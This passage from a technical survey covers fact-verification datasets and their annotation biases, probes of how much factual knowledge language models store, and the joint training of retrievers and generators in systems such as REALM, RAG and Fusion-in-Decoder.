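UNC-NLP's winning system matched words in the claim against page titles, ranked the pages partly by page views, and chose sentences with a trained neural network. Its score was only 4 points below its label accuracy, compared with 21 points for the baseline, so it usually had the evidence when it had the right label. But irrelevant sentences didn't lower a system's score as long as the right ones were among its five. More than three quarters of the sentences that UCL and Athene returned were not in the annotated evidence, so using them to check a claim would be tedious. Papelo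 returned far fewer irrelevant sentences but missed half of the evidence sets.

### Guessing the label from the claim

A system could also find the right sentences and then choose the label without relying on them. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for always giving the same label, and came within 8 points of the classifier from UNC-NLP's winning system.

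The annotators' wording often revealed a claim's label. About a fifth of all training claims were refuted, but 83 percent of those containing "did not" were. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" were similarly strong signs of a refuted claim. Thorne and colleagues had partly anticipated this and made the annotation software highlight the word "not", but annotators who avoided it often chose another negative phrase. BERT might also have learned some of the facts in pretraining, so Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler model using word embeddings without prior knowledge. It still scored 54.1 percent, compared with 57.3 percent with ordinary embeddings, which suggests that wording mattered more than prior knowledge.

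This undermines the main reason for using retrieval. Schuster and colleagues gave the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had failed to ever win Wimbledon, which was true until she won it in July 2019. Once Wikipedia is updated, a system that reads the evidence will change its answer, but one that relies on the words "failed to" will not.

To measure the problem, they took 239 claims with their evidence and, for each, wrote a new claim and new evidence stating a contrary fact. They then paired both the old and new claims with both pieces of evidence. The following example uses a claim about the actor Tim Roth.

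| | Evidence: "English actor and director" | Evidence: "American actor and director" |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Roth is an English actor | Supported | Refuted |
| Claim: Roth is an American actor | Refuted | Supported |

Every claim appears once with each label, so a model that looks only at the claim gets 50 percent. On this symmetric test set of 956 claim-evidence pairs, BERT's accuracy was 58.3 percent, down from 86.2 percent on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims. The UNC-NLP classifier fell from 81.8 to 58.7 percent. The test may be slightly unfair to models that have learned real-world facts, since much of the new evidence is false, such as a statement that Aristotle never visited Athens. But a system that checks claims against a source should be able to report whether the source supports them, even when the source is wrong.

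Schuster and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by giving some training examples more weight. For example, a supported claim containing "did not" counted more than a refuted one. They chose the weights so that each phrase appeared about equally often with each label. After weighting, the refuted share of claims containing "did not" fell from 83 to 35 percent. The method raised BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set by 3.3 points, to 61.6 percent, but lowered it on the original claims by 1.6 points.

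A later method recovered more. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) trains a claim-only model alongside the main one and, in its most successful version, multiplies their predicted probabilities during training. The claim-only model already accounts for the giveaway phrases, so the main model gains little by learning them. According to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), this raised accuracy on the symmetric set from 56.5 to 66.3 percent and lowered it by 1.5 points on the original claims. That closed about a third of the gap between the two tests.

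Models could still make use of the evidence. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, scored 61.5 percent on FEVER when given only the claims and 88.9 percent when also given the evidence. But on two other fact-checking datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it did better without the accompanying text.

### Scientific claims

*Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SciFact, a smaller dataset of 1,409 claims to check against 5,183 research abstracts, mostly in biomedicine. Annotators wrote the claims from sentences citing another paper, without seeing the cited abstract, so they could not copy its wording. An expert wrote the negated claims and avoided obvious words like "not". A model that saw only the claims did poorly, so these precautions seem to have worked.

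Each SciFact label applies to a claim and one abstract, because deciding whether a scientific claim is true overall would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Abstracts can conflict. When Wadden and colleagues tried their system on claims about COVID-19, it found one abstract supporting a claim that the drugs lopinavir and ritonavir had helped coronavirus patients, and another reporting that such drugs had failed. Experts judged the system's evidence plausible for 23 of 36 COVID-19 claims.

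Other datasets made the search harder or the evidence more varied. SciFact-Open expanded the collection to 500,000 abstracts, according to *Matter-of-Fact* (2025). *FEVEROUS* (2021) used tables as well as sentences from Wikipedia as evidence, and its baseline scored only 0.18 out of 1.

### Real claims and the open web

FEVER's claims were artificial, so *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) used 4,568 real claims from articles by 50 fact-checking organisations. Annotators broke each check into questions and answered them using web pages that, as far as they could tell, were published before the claim. Another annotator then had to reach the same verdict from the questions and answers alone.

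In 2020, for example, the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. The answers gave emissions of 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 and 6,472 million in 2017, but also an estimated 3.4 percent rise in carbon dioxide emissions in 2018. The verdict was "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", a fourth label for claims on which sources disagree or which mislead by omission.

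Many web pages can establish the same fact, so a system cannot be expected to return the annotators' exact sentences. Schlichtkrull and colleagues instead scored the evidence by

u = (1/|Y|) · max Σ f(ŷ, y),

where Y is the annotators' list of question-answer pairs y, f measures word overlap, and the maximum is over ways of matching each y with a different pair ŷ from the system. If u was below 0.25, the verdict earned nothing. This was a crude test. When two groups of annotators worked on the same 100 claims, their evidence matched at only 0.22 on average, often because they had used different sources. To compare South Africa's drinking with other countries', one annotator might look up its rank in Africa and another its consumption in litres per person.

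If the evidence is not tested, though, a correct verdict can hide made-up evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT, which had no search tool, about a claim on the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens. It correctly answered "supported" but attributed the figures to a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist.

Three annual competitions were based on AVeriTeC, but their scores do not measure progress from year to year because the organisers kept changing the test.

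| Year | Conditions | Winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Any model | 63% | 11% |
| 2025 | Open models on one graphics processor, new claims, new evidence score | 33% | 20% |
| 2026 | Claims that combine text and images | 55% | 11% |

The 2024 result may be somewhat inflated. Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, found that the documents they had supplied included human fact-checks of some test claims. Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, allowed each system an average of one minute per claim.

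Unclear claims remained the hardest. In 2025 no entrant scored above 10 percent on either "not enough evidence" or conflicting claims. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner, HUMANE, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored zero on claims without enough evidence. There were few such claims, and 78 percent of the test claims were refuted, so a system could do well by leaning towards "refuted". Because fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, systems can also guess "refuted" without evidence. On AVeriTeC's development set, always answering "refuted" would be right 61 percent of the time. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports 53.2 percent for GPT-4o without evidence and 72.4 percent for InFact, a system that gave the same model retrieved documents.

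### Entailment models as judges

The new evidence score of 2025, Ev2R, replaced word overlap with a language model that judges entailment. The model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and checks whether the system's evidence supports each one:

recall = (annotators' facts that the system's evidence supports) / (all the annotators' facts).

A verdict counts only if recall is above 0.5. Suppose the judge splits the emissions evidence into three facts, one per answer, and a system finds the totals for 2007 and 2017 but not the rise in 2018. Its recall of 0.67 passes the threshold even though it missed the fact that makes the claim misleading. FEVER's rule would have required all three facts.

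The choice of score greatly affected the ranking. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025), by the winning team, lists both scores for seven systems. Under the old score, the baseline would have come first and the winner fifth. The new ranking is probably better, because the old score had almost no correlation with human ratings of the evidence in 2024. Akhtar and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between Ev2R and human ratings of how much of the annotators' evidence a system had covered. On the image claims of 2026, this correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.50 between two human raters.

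Later systems that write answers with citations adopted both parts of this approach. Their developers came to treat evidence as part of a correct answer, and evaluators used entailment models to judge whether a cited passage supported a generated sentence. Schuster and colleagues' results are a reason to test these models on pairs where the sentence stays the same and the passage changes, since a model might otherwise approve any plausible sentence. The models also have to check the sentence against the cited source itself. AVeriTeC's original score compared a system's evidence only with the annotators' evidence, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues warned that this score could not detect an answer that the linked page did not support.

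## Language models as knowledge bases

Searching millions of passages for every question is worthwhile only if the model cannot answer without them. By 2019 it was clear that language models learned many facts in training, and for about the next two years researchers debated whether this parametric knowledge could make retrieval unnecessary.

### The LAMA probe

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues compared language models with knowledge bases such as Wikidata, which store facts as triples of subject, relation and object, for example (Dante, born in, Florence). Extracting triples from text takes a series of programs, and errors accumulate from one to the next. A language model needs only the text, and people can query it in ordinary words.

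Petroni and colleagues built a test, LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), that turns each fact into a sentence with a blank for the object. They counted a model as knowing the fact if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ____", BERT-large, a version of BERT with 340 million parameters, gave Rome and Florence probabilities of about 17 percent each, Naples 15 percent, and Milan and Bologna 8 or 9 percent. The correct answer is Florence, but BERT ranked Rome slightly higher, so it scored zero for this fact.

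On LAMA's largest part, 34,039 facts from Wikidata, BERT-large scored 32.3 percent. A conventional extraction program scored 33.8 percent, even with help from Petroni and colleagues, who gave it sentences stating the facts and helped it match the names. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent. BERT did best on one-to-one relations such as capitals (74.5 percent) and worst on many-to-many relations such as shared borders (24.3 percent). On 305 SQuAD questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences, it scored 17.4 percent, against 37.5 percent for DrQA, which could search Wikipedia. But the right answer was among BERT's top ten answers 57.1 percent of the time, not far behind DrQA's 63.5 percent.

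Petroni and colleagues concluded that language models "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text. They also warned that BERT might have learned only which names tend to occur together.

### Closed-book T5

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. They took T5, a Google model pretrained to fill in missing stretches of text, and trained it further on questions and answers without any documents. They compared this to a closed-book exam. The table gives exact-match scores, and its last row shows the retrieval system DPR's best results.

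| System | Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 23.8 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 28.7 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 35.1 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 42.3 |
| T5-11B, extra pretraining | 11 billion | 34.8 | 40.8 | 51.0 |
| DPR | – | 41.5 | 42.4 | 57.9 |

Remarkably, T5-11B nearly matched ORQA's 33.3 on Natural Questions without retrieving any text. But a fiftyfold increase in parameters added only 6.7 points there, or about 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, T5 would have needed about two trillion parameters to match DPR. *REALM* (Guu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reproduced an earlier set of T5 results that shows a similarly small gain, from 27.0 to 34.5. Size helped much more on TriviaQA, where the score rose by 18.5 points.

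In extra pretraining, T5 filled in names and dates missing from Wikipedia sentences. This raised its TriviaQA score by 8.7 points, more than the 7.2 points gained by increasing the model's size from 3 to 11 billion parameters. *Studying Strategically* (2020) took such results as a sign that the choice of what a model is trained on could matter more than its size.

Exact-match scoring also undercounted correct answers from a model that wrote its own. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 answers marked wrong and found that 20 were right but phrased differently, 20 were right but missing from the answer key, and 17 were to questions that nobody could answer without more context. Correcting for these cases raised the score to 57.8, though the same correction would also raise the scores of retrieval systems somewhat. However, about a third of the test questions reword a training question, so T5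 could have learned some answers from the training questions themselves.

### Guessing from names

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, argued that LAMA rewarded good guesses. BERT correctly answered that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but it answered Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also answered Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis, both French-speaking actors. These errors suggest that BERT may have guessed the correct answer for Marais from his name too.

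Poerner and colleagues removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. One filter deleted those with the answer inside the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, a second filter asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name suggested, and deleted the question if the right answer was among the top three. The smaller BERT's score fell from 29.2 to 20.2 percent. A version of BERT that received an embedding of the person or thing in place of the name fell by less than one point, so the remaining questions were not simply harder. Clues in names therefore explain a good part of BERT's score, but not most of it.

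### Ignoring "not"

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61 percent as the completion of "Birds can ____" and about 74 percent as the completion of "Birds cannot ____". A sentence and its negation should never have the same correct answer, but BERT's first choice stayed the same for 45 percent of facts in one of the two largest groups of Wikidata relations and 54 percent in the other.

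This alone doesn't show that BERT hadn't stored the fact that birds fly, since it may have processed the question incorrectly. Training also fixed the problem in a small artificial language, where BERT learned from sentences labelled true or false and then classified every new sentence correctly, negated or not. BERT models trained on FEVER had, if anything, relied too much on phrases like "did not".

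In their other, more worrying test, they put one wrong word in front of prompts that BERT had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ____", which BERT completed with "talk". When the word was a plausible wrong answer, BERT lost about 60 percent of its correct answers in those same two groups, and nearly all of its correct birthplaces. A person would ignore the extra word. This is a problem for retrieval too, because a misleading passage might cause the model to get a fact wrong that it would otherwise get right.

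### Prompt wording

*How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) found that small changes in wording could change BERT's answers, which should not happen with a knowledge base. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in sentences about athletes' positions raised accuracy by 23.2 points. BERT wrongly completed "DirectX is developed by ____" with "Intel", but correctly completed "____ released the DirectX" with "Microsoft".

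Jiang and colleagues argued, as Petroni and colleagues had, that LAMA's scores are a lower bound on what a model has stored, because a badly worded prompt can fail to retrieve a fact. Jiang's team collected better prompts by searching Wikipedia for phrases that link known subjects and objects, and by translating existing prompts into German and back. A weighted combination of prompts raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1 to 39.6 percent. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, reached 48.6 percent by optimising the prompt as a series of embeddings, which need not correspond to any words.

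But a better score may not mean better recall. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, noticed that the prompt "x was born in y" found people's places of work far more often (40 percent) than "x used to work in y" (11 percent), presumably because it made BERT name the cities most common in the answer key. They built a new test, WIKI-UNI, with the same relations but every answer equally common, and BERT's precision fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. The five most common correct answers per relation now covered only 8 percent of cases, but the five answers BERT gave most often still made up 52 percent of its predictions, a pattern Cao and colleagues called "guided guessing".

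That seems to describe much of BERT's behaviour, but not all of it. Always giving one answer per relation would score under 2 percent on WIKI-UNI, so BERT's answers, which scored 16.5 percent, must depend on the subject, whether through stored facts or clues in the name. Some of the fall may also have come from less common answers, which BERT would have seen less often in training.

Zhong and colleagues ran similar tests on their own prompts. A simple word-counting classifier, trained only on the facts used to tune the prompts, got 24.6 percent of LAMA right. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Tuned prompts even produced some correct answers from a network with random word embeddings. So 48.6 percent is not a safe lower bound on BERT's knowledge. Still, their prompts beat earlier ones on facts these controls could not predict,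 which suggests that part of the gain was real.

Defenders could also point to larger models and more training. *Studying Strategically* noted that GPT-3 was competitive on closed-book questions without training on the task, and *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) concluded that supervised training makes models much less sensitive to distracting or negated prompts. Models are still sensitive to wording, though less than before. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), rewording only the wrong options of a multiple-choice science test lowered the accuracy of small models by 12 or 13 percent, and frontier models also showed gaps, though smaller ones.

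### The case for external memory

Even a model with perfect recall would be hard to update, and its facts would be hard to trace to a source. Guu and colleagues also argued that a network must keep growing to store more facts. Their retrieval-augmented model REALM scored 40.4 on Natural Questions with about a thirtieth of T5-11B's parameters.

Roberts and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses in T5, which also "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Training does not guarantee that the model learns any particular fact. It could also give outdated answers. When asked who was secretary of state for Northern Ireland, T5 named James Brokenshire, but the answer key listed his successor, Karen Bradley.

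Language models can also combine the knowledge in their parameters with search. *BERT-kNN* (2020) added a search component to BERT and gained about 10 points on LAMA. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes earlier experiments in which giving BERT relevant passages significantly raised its scores without further training. Cao and colleagues found that such passages helped mainly when they contained the answer or made it easy to reconstruct. They rightly considered this a flaw in the evidence that BERT stores facts, though retrieval systems are meant to supply the answer.

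### Rare facts

Later studies found that parametric knowledge is weakest on subjects that few people write about. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions with about 10 such documents and over 55 percent of those with 10,000.

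Experiments by Kandpal and colleagues provide good evidence that models answer rare questions badly because the training data contains few relevant documents, not because the questions are harder. People who could see the source text did best on the rarest questions. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but little on those that had had few, which the first model already answered badly.

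"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people or a strong retrieval system on rare questions. This extrapolates by a factor of more than five million, so the number means little. Retrieval was a much more practical remedy. Adding three paragraphs found by BM25 improved the open GPT-Neo models at every level of rarity, and most of all on rare facts.

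In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about famous and obscure subjects, and measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15 and 16 percent, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19 percent. Increasing model size helped mostly on popular subjects. With one retrieved paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on questions about the obscure ones.

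Retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate on questions about popular subjects, because the retrieved paragraph was misleading. Mallen and colleagues therefore had the system search only when a subject's popularity fell below a threshold. This improved accuracy and roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3.

Later models showed the same pattern. In *Head-to-Tail* (2023), GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones, and its accuracy was only 48 percent on general-knowledge questions about popular subjects. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia concluded in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) that scaling has improved average performance but failures on rare knowledge persist.

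### Closed-book accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Models now recall far more than T5 did. A common test is SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 short factual questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. OpenAI had selected the original questions to be hard for GPT-4. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores of 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a similar test of 2,104 hard questions whose answers are all in Wikipedia. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 55.8 percent on this test and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 percent, so at the end of 2025 the better of the two still failed on about a quarter of the questions.

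*Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, and found that writing out a chain of reasoning first helped them recall facts. Because the parameters are the same in both conditions, this is better evidence than before for the argument that a model's answers to a given prompt show only a lower bound on what it knows.

Scores also depend on whether a model is willing to guess. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2 percent. Google's official score gives some credit for declining:

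F = 2ca / (c + a),

where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share correct among those attempted. Suppose one model attempts half the questions and gets 80 percent of those right, while another attempts all of them and gets 45 percent right. The cautious model has fewer correct answers (40 percent) but a higher F (0.53 against 0.45). Epoch AI counts only correct answers, and since August 2026 it has told models to guess, which brought refusals below 1 percent on average. That makes for a fairer comparison of what models have stored, but it no longer shows whether they can tell when they don't know.

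A few researchers have instead tried to keep facts out of the parameters. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) trained models on anonymised text, so that they would learn to use language without learning about particular people and places. On LAMA, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.8 percent, compared with 40.3 percent for one trained on ordinary text. When given a passage to answer from, the knowledgeless models were better at estimating how likely their answers were to be right.

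## Training retriever and generator together

DPR learned to retrieve from questions paired with passages that answered them. In 2020, researchers at Google and Facebook built two systems, REALM and RAG, that could also learn from the model's own predictions. When a retrieved passage made the correct output more probable, training raised that passage's score, even if nobody had labelled it as relevant. ORQA had trained the question half of its retriever in much the same way. REALM trained both halves, using ordinary text with words removed, which is far more plentiful than questions.

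### Rewarding passages that help

REALM, the Google system, fills in missing words and can look up a Wikipedia passage before each guess. Guu and colleagues gave the example "We paid twenty ____ at the Buckingham Palace gift shop." The missing word, "pounds", is easier to predict after reading that Buckingham Palace is the London residence of the British monarchy, so the retriever should learn to fetch that sentence. But the training text doesn't record which document would have helped. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like this a latent variable, and they deal with it by averaging over its possible values. If x is the sentence with the gap, y the missing word and z a document, then

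p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|z,x) p(z|x).

Here p(z|x) is the probability that the retriever assigns to the document, and p(y|z,x) is the probability of the right word after reading it. As in DPR, each document's score f(x,z) is the dot product of two embeddings. REALM turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(z|x) = exp f(x,z) / Σ_z′ exp f(x,z′).

Training tries to increase log p(y|x). Suppose it raises one document's score slightly. That document's probability then rises at the rate p(z|x)[1 − p(z|x)], and the probability of every other document z′ falls at the rate p(z|x)p(z′|x). Putting these changes into the sum gives

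∂p(y|x)/∂f(x,z) = p(z|x)[p(y|z,x) − p(y|x)].

The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. Dividing by p(y|x) therefore gives the weight with which training pushes the document's score up or down:

r(z) = [p(y|z,x)/p(y|x) − 1] p(z|x).

The weight is positive only when the document makes the right word more probable than the documents do on average. The following example uses a corpus of three documents and invented probabilities.

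| Document | Retrieval probability | Probability of "pounds" after reading it | r(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About gift shops | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.33 |
| Buckingham Palace is in London | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.50 |
| About Buckingham, Virginia | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.17 |

The average probability of "pounds" is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.30. For the London document, r(z) is (0.8/0.30 − 1) × 0.3 = 0.50. If training added r(z) to each of the three documents' scores, the London document's retrieval probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.48, and the probability of "pounds" from 0.30 to 0.43.

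The weight r(z) is also the amount by which knowing the answer raises the document's probability. By Bayes' rule, the London document's probability given the answer "pounds" is 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. Subtracting its original probability of 0.30 gives 0.50 again.

A passage can help a model produce the right words without being evidence for them. *Simple and Efficient ways to Improve REALM* (Balachandran, Vaswani and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in REALM. When the model was trained to answer questions, training rewarded its retriever for finding any passage that contained the answer. For a question about which president supported the creation of the US Environmental Protection Agency, REALM retrieved a passage about Richard Nixon's electoral strategy in the South, which contains the correct name but doesn't mention the agency.

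### Searching 13 million passages

REALM retrieved from just over 13 million Wikipedia passages, far too many to read for every training sentence. Guu and colleagues therefore summed over only the eight highest-scoring passages, assuming that nearly all the others had a probability close to zero. The drawback of this top-k approximation is that a useful passage outside the top k provides no training signal.

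Like DPR, REALM found passages in an index of embeddings computed in advance. But each training step changed the passage encoder, so the index went out of date almost immediately. REALM therefore ran two jobs at once. One trained the model while the other re-embedded all the passages with a recent copy of the encoder, producing a new index about every 500 steps. Between updates, REALM used the old index only to choose candidate passages, and recomputed their scores with the current encoder.

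Frequent index refreshes turned out to be essential. REALM's exact match on the Natural Questions development set was 38.2, but it fell to 28.7 with an index thirty times as stale. ORQA scored 31.3 without this extra pretraining, so doing it with a very stale index seems to have been worse than skipping it.

Guu and colleagues also needed training examples in which retrieval would help. A model can complete "I am so thirsty. I need to ____ water" without looking anything up. They therefore removed names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", which a model often cannot guess from the rest of the sentence. Removing random tokens instead lowered exact match from 38.2 to 32.3, and removing random stretches of text lowered it to 35.3. Some names are still easy to guess, so they always included an empty "null document" among the eight candidates. When retrieval was unnecessary, credit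 could go to this document rather than to an arbitrary passage that the retriever would then learn to favour.

When a training sentence came from Wikipedia, REALM also excluded the passage containing it from retrieval, because otherwise the retriever would have learned to look for identical strings. REALM first trained the retriever on the inverse cloze task, as ORQA had, because the model would have learned to ignore the passages if the first ones had been irrelevant.

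On the Natural Questions test set, REALM scored 40.4 with 330 million parameters, while the closed-book T5 scored 34.5 with 11 billion. ORQA, which scored 33.3, is a better baseline for judging REALM's method because the two systems had the same size and the same training on questions. Most of the gain over ORQA came from the retriever. On the development questions, REALM's retriever with ORQA's reader scored 37.4, while ORQA's retriever with REALM's reader scored 35.3.

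Balachandran and colleagues found that REALM had been "significantly undertrained" on questions, which were processed one at a time on a single graphics processor. They used larger batches, an exact search, more passages and human labels for the right passages. Their version scored 44.8 with no change to the model's design, a bigger improvement than many new designs of the time achieved.

### RAG

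REALM still copied its answers out of passages. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) extended joint training to a model that writes its own text. Its system, RAG, combined DPR's retriever with BART, a generator with 406 million parameters. Both were already trained, the retriever on labelled passages, so RAG needed no special pretraining.

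Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of averaging over documents. RAG-Sequence assumes that one document accounts for the whole answer:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ_z p(z|x) Π_i p(y_i | x, z, y_1…y_{i−1}).

RAG-Token averages separately for each token y_i, so different documents can contribute to different parts:

p(y|x) ≈ Π_i Σ_z p(z|x) p(y_i | x, z, y_1…y_{i−1}).

Both sums run over only the top k documents. The difference between them matters when no single document contains all the information needed. For example, when RAG was asked to write a *Jeopardy!* clue for the answer Hemingway, it named *The Sun Also Rises* and *A Farewell to Arms*, which were mentioned in separate retrieved passages. Suppose each passage has a retrieval probability of 0.5, and the model, given a passage, assigns a probability of 0.9 to the title mentioned there and 0.1 to the other. If each title is treated as one token, RAG-Sequence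 gives the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, while RAG-Token gives it (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1)² = 0.25. RAG-Token did better at writing clues, and RAG-Sequence did slightly better on most question-answering datasets.

RAG's joint training updated BART and the question encoder but left the passage encoder as DPR had trained it, because changing it would have meant repeatedly re-embedding 21 million passages, as REALM did. Lewis and colleagues got strong results without this step. They also tried REALM's null document, but it didn't help. RAG learned to fetch the same few passages for questions that were unlikely to benefit from retrieval, which served much the same purpose.

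On Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence scored 44.5, against 41.5 for DPR's own question-answering system. On TriviaQA it scored 56.8, slightly below DPR's 57.9. To measure how much joint training contributed, Lewis and colleagues repeated the experiments with a retriever kept fixed during training. The table gives results on development data, with exact match for Natural Questions and the percentage of correct labels for FEVER.

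| Retriever | Natural Questions, RAG-Token | Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.7 | 31.8 | 75.1 |
| DPR, unchanged | 37.8 | 41.2 | 72.9 |
| DPR, trained with the generator | 43.5 | 44.0 | 74.5 |

Replacing BM25 with DPR, without further training, added 8 or 9 points on Natural Questions, and joint training added another 3 to 6. Most of the benefit of learned retrieval on this dataset came from the labelled passages that DPR had trained on. BM25 did best on FEVER, perhaps because FEVER's claims name the people and places that a system has to look up.

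Lewis and colleagues found that joint training failed on some tasks. In story writing, the retriever "collapsed" and fetched the same documents for every input. The generator learned to ignore them, and RAG performed no better than BART.

### Reading 100 passages at once

RAG's generator makes a separate prediction from each retrieved passage and then averages the predictions. Meta AI's *Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2020) called this "late fusion". The average weights each prediction by its passage's retrieval probability, so errors in the output can be used to train the retriever. But because the generator reads one passage at a time, it cannot easily compare or combine passages.

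*Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder, an efficient way to answer questions using many passages together. The system uses T5, which has an encoder that turns the input into vectors and a decoder that writes the output. The encoder processes each passage separately, along with the question. The decoder then receives the vectors from all the passages and can draw on any of them for each word of the answer.

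Encoding the passages separately saves computation because the encoder compares every token with every other token in its input. Encoding one hundred passages of 250 tokens as a single text requires 25,000², or 625 million, comparisons, while encoding them separately requires 100 × 250², or 6.25 million. With separate encoding, the encoder's work grows in proportion to the number of passages rather than to the square of that number.

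Fusion-in-Decoder, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and 100 passages, scored 51.4 on Natural Questions and 67.6 on TriviaQA, well above RAG on both. A version with 220 million parameters scored 48.2 on Natural Questions. Going from 10 passages to 100 improved the smaller version by 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 on TriviaQA, whereas most systems that copied their answers from the passages stopped improving at 10 to 20. Training on 100 passages took 425 GPU hours. Izacard and Grave reduced this to 147 hours by using fewer passages until the last 1,000 steps, which lowered the score by only half a point.

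Fusion-in-Decoder did this using DPR without further training, and Izacard and Grave left joint training for future work. With BM25 instead of DPR, the larger version still scored 44.1 on Natural Questions, almost the same as RAG with its jointly trained retriever. The two systems used different generators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, but reading more passages together seems to have helped more than training the retriever and generator together.

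These results supported the idea that retrieval allows smaller models, if size is measured in parameters, but the knowledge still has to be stored. RAG's index held 15.3 billion numbers and needed about 100 gigabytes of memory, or 36 after compression. Izacard and Grave estimated that their system with BM25 needed roughly as much memory to store information as the 11-billion-parameter T5.

### Joint training after 2020

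Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* that developers now usually train the retriever and generator separately. They consider this a mistake because the retriever cannot improve as the generator learns. They also object to the top-k approximation because it biases the training signal by leaving out all but the k highest-ranked documents.

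Their experiments suggest that the value of joint training varies a lot between datasets. They trained a newer retriever by RAG's method and measured how often its top ten passages included the one that GPT-4o had picked as most relevant. This rose only from 63.7 to 67.0 percent on Natural Questions, but from 36.8 to 68.7 percent on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions. Their own method, which also trains a second retriever that can see the correct answer, raised these figures a little further, to 67.3 and 71.3 percent.

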